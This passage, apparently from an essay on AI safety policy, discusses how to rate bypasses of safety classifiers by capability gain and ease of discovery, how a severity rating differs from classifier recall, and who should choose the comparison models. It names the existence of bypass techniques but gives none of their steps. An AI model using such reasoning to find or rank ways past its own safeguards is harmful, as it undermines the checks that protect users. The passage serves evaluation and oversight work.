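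On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would also score zero for capability gain, since weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. It would presumably score much higher for ease of discovery. But the rating depends on which flaws the testers try and which models they compare, and a developer rating a bypass of its own model benefits from a low score. An outside body such as the government's testing centre could choose the comparison instead.

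A severity rating describes one successful method, so it can't replace recall, the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches. A classifier could catch 99.9% of harmful requests and still have a critical weakness if the remaining 0.1% came from one public method that worked for every kind of attack. If everything a classifier missed was easy to get elsewhere, it could catch only half of harmful requests and still have no bypass rated above zero for capability gain. In Amer and colleagues' formula for expected damage, capability gain mostly concerns the damage from each success, while recall affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. Neither measures the share of use that is hostile, and incident reports don't either.
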